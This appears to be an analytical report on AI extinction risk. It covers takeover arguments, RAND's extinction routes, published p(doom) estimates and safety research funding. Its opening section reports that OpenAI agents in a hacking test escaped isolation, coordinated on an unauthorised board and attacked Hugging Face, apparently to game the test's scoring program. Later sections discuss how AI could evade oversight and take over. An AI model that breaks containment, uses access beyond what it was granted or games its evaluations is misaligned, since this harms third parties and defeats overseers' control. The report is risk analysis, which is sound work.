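In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, in environments that should have been isolated. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to do so mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

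This supports the claim about power-seeking, on a small scale. OpenAI had given the agents an ordinary goal, to do well on a test. The agents treated access to somebody else's computers as a means to that goal, and hundreds of them worked together. The behaviour was common, though about 500 agents did not take part.

The attack on Hugging Face is much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would ultimately want. OpenAI was running a hacking test, so it had asked the agents to break into systems, though not Hugging Face's. An agent fixated on its score might have attacked Hugging Face, but so might an agent with a lasting ambition of its own, so we can't infer from the attack which kind these were. METR's account of the motive suggests they were after the score, which is closer to cheating on a test than to planning to seize power.

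The abilities were also far short of what a takeover would need. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites this year's International AI Safety Report, which found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning alone over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The report came out in February, and the attack in July suggests that AI is gaining at least one of these abilities, getting into real-world systems. Nothing in METR's findings suggests that the agents could have kept running after OpenAI turned off the computers.

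### Whether it could overpower people

Greater intelligence doesn't guarantee control. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are far more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. A machine seeking power would need computers, money and either robots or people to do its physical work. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, and scientific experiments take time however fast the scientist thinks. People defending against the machine would also have AI.

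Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base their argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) on such limits. They distinguish what a system is capable of from the power people give it. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They expect people to trust a system with important jobs only after it has worked well in minor ones. They would therefore put less effort into giving AI perfect goals and more into monitoring it, restricting its access and making society better able to absorb failures.

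Nate Soares of MIRI thinks a superintelligence would not wait for people to trust it. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that the scarce resource is high-quality thought, and that a good enough mind with an internet connection could earn money anonymously, hire people who never learn whom they work for, and design molecular machines that spread silently and kill everyone at once. Because a design that is 90% right does not do 90% of the damage, he also expects such abilities to arrive abruptly.

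Carlsmith replied that the first aeroplanes flew badly and later ones flew better. He added that without nanotechnology, engineered biology or unlimited hacking, it is much harder to construct a scenario of sudden conquest. I think his argument is stronger, because nobody has shown that thought alone, without years of failed experiments, could produce the machines Soares describes.

However, a takeover need not be sudden or the work of one machine. Carlsmith imagines many AI systems, none of them dominant, gaining influence mostly by peaceful means such as selling useful services. If they came to run most of science and the economy while pursuing their own aims, people would be in a weak position even without any violence. Slow adoption makes a quick coup less likely, but it protects much less against this gradual takeover, because AI still ends up running most things. Narayanan and Kapoor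 also describe how careful organisations give AI systems access, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face acted without being given any.

### Whether anyone would stop it

Steven Pinker responds to the idea of an all-powerful malevolent computer by saying, "The way to deal with this threat is straightforward: don't build one." Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. Blake Richards and colleagues made a more detailed argument in 2023. They said a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen, so it would have reason to keep us alive until machines ran the whole economy. They also said people would see that changeover coming and could change their minds before it was complete.

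Swoboda and colleagues agree that people have real choices before anyone builds a superintelligence. They doubt that choices made afterwards would help much, because a superintelligence by definition plans and persuades better than people do, and could probably find resources without our help. This argument is weaker for a system only slightly better than people. People might still be able to switch off such a system for months or years, and what they do in that time could decide the outcome.

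They also examine an argument that every AI disaster would require some human failing, such as haste or greed, so governments should work on those failings and need not spend much on superintelligence. If every mistake counts as a failing, the claim is true of all technology and gives no guidance. If only some mistakes count, somebody has to study the possible disasters to find out which ones would require a failing.

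Carlsmith mainly hopes that smaller failures would come first and frighten people into acting. After a bad enough accident, companies might recall products and governments might pass laws or sign treaties. Similarly, nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, and scientists have left human cloning alone largely for ethical reasons. But clear warnings are sometimes not enough, as with climate change. A cautious developer may also lose business to a reckless one, and a machine might give no warning, waiting to act until it expected to win.

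The 2026 record of people noticing and reacting to AI misbehavior is mixed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI needed until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, to find that its own agents had probably carried it out. In August it halted training of its latest models for two weeks, then resumed under tighter controls. Gulf News also reports that Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks, because it said less cautious rivals would pull ahead. The week's delay was tolerable because the attack was aimed at a better test score, but a similar delay might not be if the agents had a more harmful goal.

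### From loss of control to extinction

The RAND Corporation, a research institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, tested this last step in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of three asked whether AI could kill everyone if it tried, without assuming anything about whether it would try. Their starting hypothesis was that no scenario would conclusively show that AI could do so.

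| Route | What RAND found | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction, even with all 12,000 or so warheads | Whether survivors of a war could withstand a second disaster |
| Engineered diseases | A combination could probably come close to 100% lethality | Whether AI could reach communities that had isolated themselves |
| Deliberate heating of the climate | Enough of certain very powerful greenhouse gases would make the Earth uninhabitable | How AI could get them made in secret |

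Three reasons support the nuclear finding. People are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to reach them all, there would be less smoke than there was dust from the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

Disease is harder to dismiss as a cause of extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than that, a disease would have to kill all but about one person in a million. RAND could not say whether this was likely but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But a few hundred million tonnes of much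 stronger greenhouse gases would, and the world makes more plastic than that in a year. RAND called this a true extinction threat but said AI's part in it was unclear.

RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these routes: the aim of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it were dead. At present, an AI would shut down because the power stations would stop without people to run them.

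The Existential Risk Observatory, in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, objects that conquerors seldom kill everyone before taking control. The Netherlands, a country of nine million people, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150. The Observatory argues that an AI that gained control in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to kill everyone, by any method. A reader replied that RAND had deliberately confined itself to methods of killing, and asked for one concrete method that it had missed. Russell would say that the request is unfair, since chimpanzees could not list the ways people might wipe them out. That is true, but if people are in the same position, nobody can check the claim that such a method exists.

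RAND's study is good evidence that an AI could not easily exterminate people who could still resist. The Observatory is right that it is much weaker evidence about people who had already been defeated. Physical obstacles to killing them would be gone, so their survival would depend on whether the AI had any reason to kill them.

RAND's requirement that an AI deliberately aim at extinction looks too strict, because people have driven many species to extinction without wanting to, by taking their land. Carlsmith notes that an AI need not hate people to harm them. It might harm them because they were competing with it or trying to switch it off, or just because it was indifferent to their need for air, food and water. Russell mentions the removal of oxygen from the atmosphere as an example.

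People could also survive without being in charge. Carlsmith suggests that training might remove a system's willingness to harm people directly but leave it inclined to gather power. People and machines might also reach a compromise, though he doubts it would last. I can easily imagine people losing control without going extinct, and I know of no way to estimate how often loss of control would lead to extinction.

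### Carlsmith's multiplication

Carlsmith put a probability on each step of his own version of the argument, which sets a deadline of 2070. It concerns systems that outdo the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy, so they could fall short of superintelligence. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, filled in the same steps in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

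| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Carlsmith's running product | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 20.8% | 75% |
| Some seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 90% |
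| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 80% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 95% |
| **Result** | **about 5%** | | **about 30%** |

The safety researcher Rohin Shah reports in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3% from the same scheme and then revised it to about 4%. Soares used a shorter version with three steps, assigned the steps probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, and got 77%.

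Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10% in May 2022. Updating only the first two numbers in his table gives nearly the same result. He had allowed a one in five chance that systems able to plan would not be very useful, but AI companies are now competing to sell them. If we assume that such systems are both possible and worth building, his other four numbers multiply to 9.9%.

Carlsmith's critics think that multiplying the probabilities of separate steps makes the answer too low. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". People hesitate to give any single step more than 90%, but six steps at 90% each come to only 53%, and at 80% each they come to 26%. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened when they estimate a later one. Suppose misaligned AI has just done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's precautions. Anyone who lived through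 that would have less faith in further precautions, and might raise Carlsmith's 40% for the next step to 60%. That change alone would raise his total to 7.7%.

Lifland instead objects that the steps lead readers to ask whether one dangerous system would win, when safety requires that no developer ever releases a system that would. If ten developers each ran an independent 10% risk of releasing one, the chance that at least one of them did would be 65%. Real developers copy one another's methods and mistakes, which would make the combined risk lower than that, but still higher than the risk from a single developer.

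Carlsmith concedes most of this. He calls his result a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if one of his steps were false. He also replies that an argument with fewer steps can hide how many things have to go wrong. He rewrote his own argument in three steps and again got about 5%. But he had adjusted the numbers to match his first result, so the second does not confirm it.

I would not put much weight on any of the totals, but the table is useful for showing where people disagree. Lifland's total is almost six times Carlsmith's, and most of the gap comes from two rows, how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people could contain unsafe ones. Safety research bears directly on the first. The second also depends on governments and on how quickly a company notices what its agents are doing.

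None of the totals is a probability of extinction either. Carlsmith's last row gives the chance that a permanent loss of power would count as a catastrophe, and he thinks it almost certainly would, even if people lived on. An extinction estimate based on his numbers would be the 5.4% on the row above multiplied by the chance that everyone then dies. That comes to 2.7% if the chance is one in two and 4.9% if it is nine in ten.

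## Reading the published probabilities of extinction

Carlsmith wrote out his steps, so a reader can dispute any one of them. Most people who publish a p(doom), meaning their probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable catastrophe, give only the result. The published figures run from almost zero to 99%, but many are estimates of different things. Before comparing two figures, an adviser should check what event each one refers to, by what date, on what assumptions, and how the forecaster arrived at it.

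### What a number refers to

Some published probabilities are for events much milder than extinction. MIT FutureTech, a research group, asked about 24 kinds of AI risk in a survey of 272 experts, who judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a very bad cyberattack might qualify.

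Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which includes futures where everyone survives but has no power. People who repeat the results often leave out the second half. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that the median researcher sees about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes several headlines reporting that researchers in an earlier survey saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The researchers had not estimated extinction alone in either case.

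News reports also change or drop the deadlines attached to these probabilities. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave a figure of more than 10% for "the next decade", which runs to 2036. The summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes this to "this decade", which would leave only about four years. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in December 2024 that he saw a 10 to 20% chance within thirty years. Axios repeats his range with no deadline, and NDTV's *Trump Doesn't Understand AI, Says Godfather Of AI* gives the same range for the next ten years.

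Other figures are conditional. According to *Will AI kill us all* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Anyone who expects regulation can't use that figure without knowing how much Williams thinks regulation would reduce the risk. Yudkowsky's near-certainty is conditional on somebody building superintelligence, so he could keep it and still be hopeful if he expected a ban to work. Hardly anyone says whether their figure already allows for the safety research that people will do anyway, which matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to fund more.

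How the answers were gathered can matter more than all of this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave an average answer of 50.5% before the event began. The question was adapted from one that AI researchers had answered with a median of 5%. The wording differed a little and two years had passed, but people who attend an evening event on AI risk are not a random sample. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the researchers' question to 241 language models. Their 10% probably reflects expert polls in their training data, so an adviser who treated it as an independent estimate would count those polls twice.

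### The surveys of AI researchers

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the group's 2023 survey, the source of the arrival dates above. The team got answers from about 15% of the researchers it contacted. Most of the 2,778 participants answered one of three randomly assigned versions of the extinction question.

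| What AI might cause: extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| By any route, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| By any route, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Through people's inability to control advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Inability to control AI is only one route to extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction by all routes together. Yet the researchers asked about that route gave a median probability twice as high as those asked the broader question. Each researcher saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves, but naming a mechanism probably made extinction easier to picture. If narrowing the question can double the answer, the survey does not measure the risk to better than a factor of two.

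AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends varying the wording at random as a way to check how robust the answers are. The medians of 5%, 5% and 10% are fairly close, but the answers may be less robust than that suggests. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the experimenters asked. Graduates who first saw the odds of some very unlikely events gave much lower estimates. Researchers are more used to probabilities, so the effect on them might be smaller.

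The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. If nine people say 5% and a tenth says 95%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14%. The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks. For calculating expected losses, the mean is closer to the right figure, provided the respondents with extreme views are as likely to be right as anyone else.

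AI Impacts published a newer survey in September 2026, but it collected the answers in December 2024, before most of the growth in time horizons described earlier. The Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports that the team sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580. It also reports that on the question covering any route with no deadline, the median had doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean had risen slightly, from 16.2% to 18.3%.

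The doubling of the median exaggerates how far opinion moved. Respondents tend to give round numbers, and in the new survey 51% of them, across all three wordings, gave 10% or more, so the median only just reached 10%. In 2023 that share was between 41% and 51%, depending on the wording. A shift of a few percentage points could therefore double the median. A better summary of the new survey is that half of the respondents put the risk at 10% or above and a quarter put it at 25% or above.

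More recent polls are much smaller. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports an October 2026 poll by Cybernews in which more than four in ten of 103 researchers gave an AI catastrophe this century at least a 10% chance. In November, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers about extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* says that three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg answered 60 to 80%, others thought the risk was low, and a third group would not give a number because too little is known. Any average of the answers to such a poll leaves out people who decline to give a number for this reason.

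### Forecasters who had to argue

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, tried to get more considered answers through a tournament in 2022. AI experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events over months or a few years) made forecasts, read one another's reasoning and revised their forecasts. IDM gives the tournament's figure for human extinction from AI this century as near 3%, which was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters' median was about 0.4%.

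To find out why, the Institute ran a follow-up in 2023 in which eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics debated for eight weeks. The two groups ended almost as far apart as they began, with median probabilities of 20% and 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics saw considerably more danger over the next thousand years, so part of the disagreement was about how quickly AI would become powerful.

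Neither group has a track record on questions like this one. Superforecasters earned their title by predicting short-range events with checkable outcomes, such as elections. Both groups also underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters' median date for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but it happened in July 2025. These errors are a reason not to treat the lower extinction estimate as conclusive, although they do not show that either group's estimate is wrong.

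Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel about an event less extreme than extinction, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the people alive within a five-year period. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
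|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI remains a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A disaster that killed everyone within a few years would also kill a tenth of them, so the median expert could not consistently give sudden extinction a higher probability than these numbers. A slow dying-out over generations might not meet the definition. Even if progress is rapid and AI comes close to superintelligence by 2030, the upper limit is 10% for the rest of the century. Some panellists thought early disasters would lead to protective rules before anything reached that scale.

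Superforecasters think AI will probably cause serious harm, but they have doubted that the harm would extend to human extinction. On this panel, they gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% from the experts and 35% from the public.

### What named people have said, as a yearly rate

A figure for ten years and a figure for thirty become comparable when both are turned into a hazard, the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. Suppose the hazard h is the same every year. The chance of surviving T years is then (1 − h) multiplied by itself T times, and this has to equal 1 − P, where P is the published probability. So

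h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

Hinton's range of 10 to 20% over thirty years gives an h of 0.35% to 0.74% a year. A probability of 10% over ten years gives an h of 1.05% a year.

Hinton has now accepted that figure as well, telling BBC Newsnight that 10% within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. His older range comes to between 3.5% and 7.2% per decade at a constant hazard, so he appears to have become more worried. But he said this in the week when Hubinger's 10% was widely reported, and his wording sounds more like agreement with Hubinger than a calculation of his own. His 10% and Hubinger's should therefore not count as independent estimates.

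Other estimates come from interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) names Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Yann LeCun as the two ends of the range.

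| Who and when | What they said | Yearly hazard | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, December 2024 | Extinction: 10–20% within 30 years | 0.35–0.74% | BBC interview |
| Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills all humans: 10% within a decade is not unreasonable | 1.05% | International Business Times Australia |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans: more than 10% within the next decade | Above 1.05% | Los Angeles Times |
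| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly": 25% | Not possible: wider event, no deadline | Axios |
| Irving, 2026 | Extinction: about 50% | Not possible: no deadline | *Will AI kill us all* |
| Yudkowsky, 2025 | Everyone dies if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods; rejects percentages | Not possible: conditional, no deadline | International Business Times Australia |
| Yampolskiy, cited in 2025 | Existential catastrophe: 99% | Not possible: wider event, no deadline | *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* |
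| LeCun, cited in 2025 | Effectively zero | About zero | *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* |

Only three of the eight rows give a positive hazard that anyone can calculate, and two of those belong to the same man.

The constant hazard is a simplifying assumption. Hubinger says the risk from present models is low, so on his view the danger begins when AI becomes much more capable. If that takes five years and there is no risk before then, a 10% probability of extinction over the decade becomes 2.1% a year in the remaining five years.

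Two people can also give the same probability while disagreeing about the risk. One might be sure that superintelligence will arrive within ten years and give it a 10% chance of killing everyone. The other might think it has only a 20% chance of arriving by then, but a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does. Both would put the risk at 10%. They would disagree about how soon the danger comes and how hard superintelligence is to make safe, both of which a funder needs to know.

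### Objections to using the numbers at all

Some people who know the field well support Hussein Abbass's complaint that the percentages are "absolutely unscientific". Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety engineering at OpenAI and is now the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be open to disproof. Nobody can disprove Hubinger's figure, because everyone being alive in 2036 would still be consistent with a 10% chance of extinction.

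Hinton concedes the point about method, telling CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". But he argues that people have never before made beings that may soon be cleverer than they are, and that not knowing what will happen is a reason for caution. Khlaaf's test would also rule out LeCun's zero, which is no easier to check than 10%. A government that declines to name a number still has to set a research budget, and spending nothing makes sense only if the risk is tiny or research is useless. The objection does give an adviser good reason not to read much into the difference between one person's 8% and another's 12%. Axios notes that inside an AI company "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

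Self-selection is a better-founded worry. Nine out of ten researchers did not respond to the latest AI Impacts survey, and the worried ones may have been more likely to answer. Even if everyone who did not respond would have said 1%, the average across all the researchers invited would be about 2.7%. That is far below the respondents' average of 18.3%, but still a remarkable number for a profession to give about its own product. The bias could also run the other way, since AI Impacts thinks its survey under-represents staff at the leading companies, who now publish less. Palisade's interviews cannot be defended as a sample in this way, because Palisade approached people through its own contacts and admits that members of safety teams are over-represented.

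Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher probabilities, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* finds that many skilled AI experts have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. The surveys don't show whether the arguments persuade people who study them or whether people who are already frightened are the ones who study them.

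Michael Burry, the investor who foresaw the 2008 housing crash, suggests that company leaders issue these warnings either because progress has stalled and they need an excuse, or because they want to push up valuations before selling shares to the public. METR's measurements make the first explanation hard to believe. The second is more plausible, and Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invites viewers of her Palisade interview to be suspicious, because the company pays her. But a financial motive doesn't account for the warnings from Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, or for the survey results, which come mostly from researchers outside the companies that are about to sell shares.

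The same suspicion applies to people who play the danger down. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, objects to slowing development and supports President Trump's stand against it. Trump has called the fears "a hoax". Hinton answered that Huang has a large financial interest in not slowing down, because "he wants to sell more chips". That is a fair reason to give Huang's opinion less weight, as a salary from Anthropic is with Hubinger's, but it doesn't show that either of them is wrong.

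### A range to carry forward

LeCun's estimate of zero is hard to defend because it requires certainty that one of the steps in the argument for extinction fails, and nobody has shown that. Yampolskiy's 99% requires near-certainty about every step, and even some people who expect humans to lose control of AI do not expect everyone to die. An adviser can reasonably defend a probability from about 0.2% to 20% that AI will cause human extinction within the next thirty years.

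| Value | Extinction within 30 years | Yearly hazard | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2% | 0.007% | The superforecasters' 0.4% by 2100, with half of it falling in the next thirty years |
| Middle | 3% | 0.10% | The researchers' 10%, halved because some of those outcomes leave people alive, then reduced again because the question had no deadline |
| High | 20% | 0.74% | The top of Hinton's thirty-year range |

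The adjustments behind the low and middle values are judgements, and someone who made them differently could reasonably put the middle value at 1% or 5%. Extending Hubinger's 10% per decade over thirty years would give 27%, which is too close to 20% to need its own row. All three values exclude futures in which people survive but permanently lose power. Counting those would require a separate probability and a separate estimate of the harm.

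The high value is a hundred times the low one, so any calculation that uses the risk should be done with all three values. If a grant looks worthwhile even at 0.2%, the disagreement over p(doom) doesn't affect that decision. If it looks worthwhile only at 20%, the adviser should tell the funder plainly that the whole case depends on believing the more worried experts.

Averaging the three values too early would hide this. With equal weights, the average is 7.7%, and the high value supplies 86% of it. If the high value instead gets a weight of one in ten and the other two split the rest equally, the average drops to 3.4%, but more than half of it still comes from the high value. This is the correct way to average for an expected loss, since a small chance that the worried experts are right does make up much of the expected harm. But a funder who sees only "3.4%" will not know that the number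 depends mostly on how much weight the adviser gave to people like Hinton.

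## Counting current research money, people and computing power

Nobody publishes a complete account of global spending on safety research. Philanthropic funders announce many of their grants and governments announce their programmes, but AI companies disclose very little. An adviser can still estimate a rough total after deciding which spending to include.

### What counts as safety research

The British government's AI package of October 2026 shows how much the total depends on what counts as safety research. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests new AI systems and studies their risks. Under the same heading it lists £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in computer networks. A narrow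 definition includes only the £120 million, while counting everything that protects the public from AI-enabled threats brings the total to £415 million.

The broader sum is relevant to extinction because better detection of new diseases would help if an AI designed one. But disease detection doesn't help with alignment, so the narrow sum is a better measure of how much is going into that problem.

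Safety research is hard to count inside a company because the same work can serve both safety and capability. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it safer and also easier to sell. Anthropic classifies computing power as capability when it serves both equally, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A company that wanted to look responsible could classify it as safety instead and report a much larger safety effort without changing anything else.

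In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a strict rule for limiting the computing power that companies spend on capability research. They would rather misclassify some harmless work as capability research than let a company disguise capability research as something else. They also treat work that needs little computing power as negligible. This is sensible for enforcing a limit but not for counting research, because a mathematician working on alignment theory may need only a laptop. Money, people and computing power therefore need separate counts.

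### Philanthropy

Eleven funders supply most of the philanthropic money that outsiders can trace. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest. Its money comes mainly from the fortune of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises other wealthy donors. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, owns a large stake in OpenAI. The figures below come from grant databases, announcements and job advertisements as they stood in August 2026.

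| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M | 70 | Forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | 13 | First half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 2 | Guess, from $130M granted so far |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | 8 | Job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | 8 | Middle of an announced range |
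| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 2 | Guess |
| Five smaller funders | $19M | $43M | 6 | Mostly guesses |
| **Total** | **$554M** | **$1,793M** | **109** | |

For two of the smaller funders only one annual figure exists, so the table uses it for both years.

On these figures, philanthropic spending more than triples from 2025 to 2026, and the three largest funders supply 92% of the increase. Part of that growth may not be real, because Coefficient's $400 million for 2025 covers only grants it made public, and the 2026 forecast may include others. Coefficient's giving to all causes in 2025 was about $1 billion. If it gave only $400 million again in 2026, the total for that year would be about $1.2 billion.

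Some money also appears twice in the total. Lightcone Commons, one of the smaller funders, gets money from Moskovitz and from Jaan Tallinn, who also funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The three small funders most likely to be passing on the others' money expect to give $30 million between them, under 2% of the total, so this overlap has little effect on the total. Overlap between Longview's donors and other rows could have a larger effect.

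Adding what research groups receive to what funders give would count far more money twice. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, received more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, and its main supporters include Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the money will pay for more technical researchers, but also for a policy team, fellowships, workshops and hackathons. The OpenAI Foundation's programme similarly includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. If half of the $1.8 billion pays for research in the narrow sense, the philanthropic total for 2026 is about $900 million.

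### Governments

The Treasury's announcement of an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute does not specify a spending period. At $1.33 to the pound, that is about $160 million if the Institute spends it in one year, or about $53 million a year over three years. Much of it will pay for testing models, which can reveal dangers without removing them.

The Institute also leads the Alignment Project, an international group of funders that began in 2025 with about £15 million. Canada joined through CIFAR, a research organisation. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes the four projects CIFAR chose. Each receives computing power and $165,000 for a year, with a possible second year. One will use game theory to look for guarantees about how AI agents behave in groups, and another will adapt the statistics of rare events to estimate failure rates too low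 for ordinary testing to detect. CIFAR's programme now supports sixteen projects. These sums are useful for a university professor but very small compared with the philanthropic grants.

Nvidia has promised British researchers computing power worth $50 million a year for five years, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*. The computing power will support university groups led from Oxford, University College London and Imperial College, whose work includes the safety of AI agents and robots. Because the pledge is in computing power rather than cash, it cannot cover researchers' salaries.

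### What companies disclose

The most precise company figures come from Anthropic and cover one week in July 2026. Safety work took 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). This work included alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). In research carried out by AI agents, safety's share was 12%.

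Anthropic calls both figures conservative. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, it also says that computing power is an imperfect measure of effort because some safety research relies more on people. The sample covers only one week, so one large training run could lower the safety share without any cut to safety research.

Anthropic has not given a dollar figure for its spending on safety research. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that the draft of the company's IPO prospectus, which Reuters saw in September, did not disclose this spending and described the returns on it as unclear. Anthropic also acknowledged in the draft that safety research competes with model development for chips, money and skilled researchers.

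It is possible to make a rough estimate from other figures. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has worked out from the company's accounts that paying customers took at most 27 to 38% of its compute spending. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, therefore puts at least 62 to 73% elsewhere. If all of that went on research, and the July week was typical, then

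- research computing cost $5.5 to $6.5 billion in six months;
- safety's 6% of it was $330 to $390 million;
- a full year at that rate would come to about $0.7 to $0.8 billion.

That is more than the eleven philanthropic funders together gave in 2025, and it leaves out salaries. The estimate could easily be wrong by half, because some of the computing outside customer service may not be research. Even half of it would still make Anthropic one of the world's largest funders of safety research.

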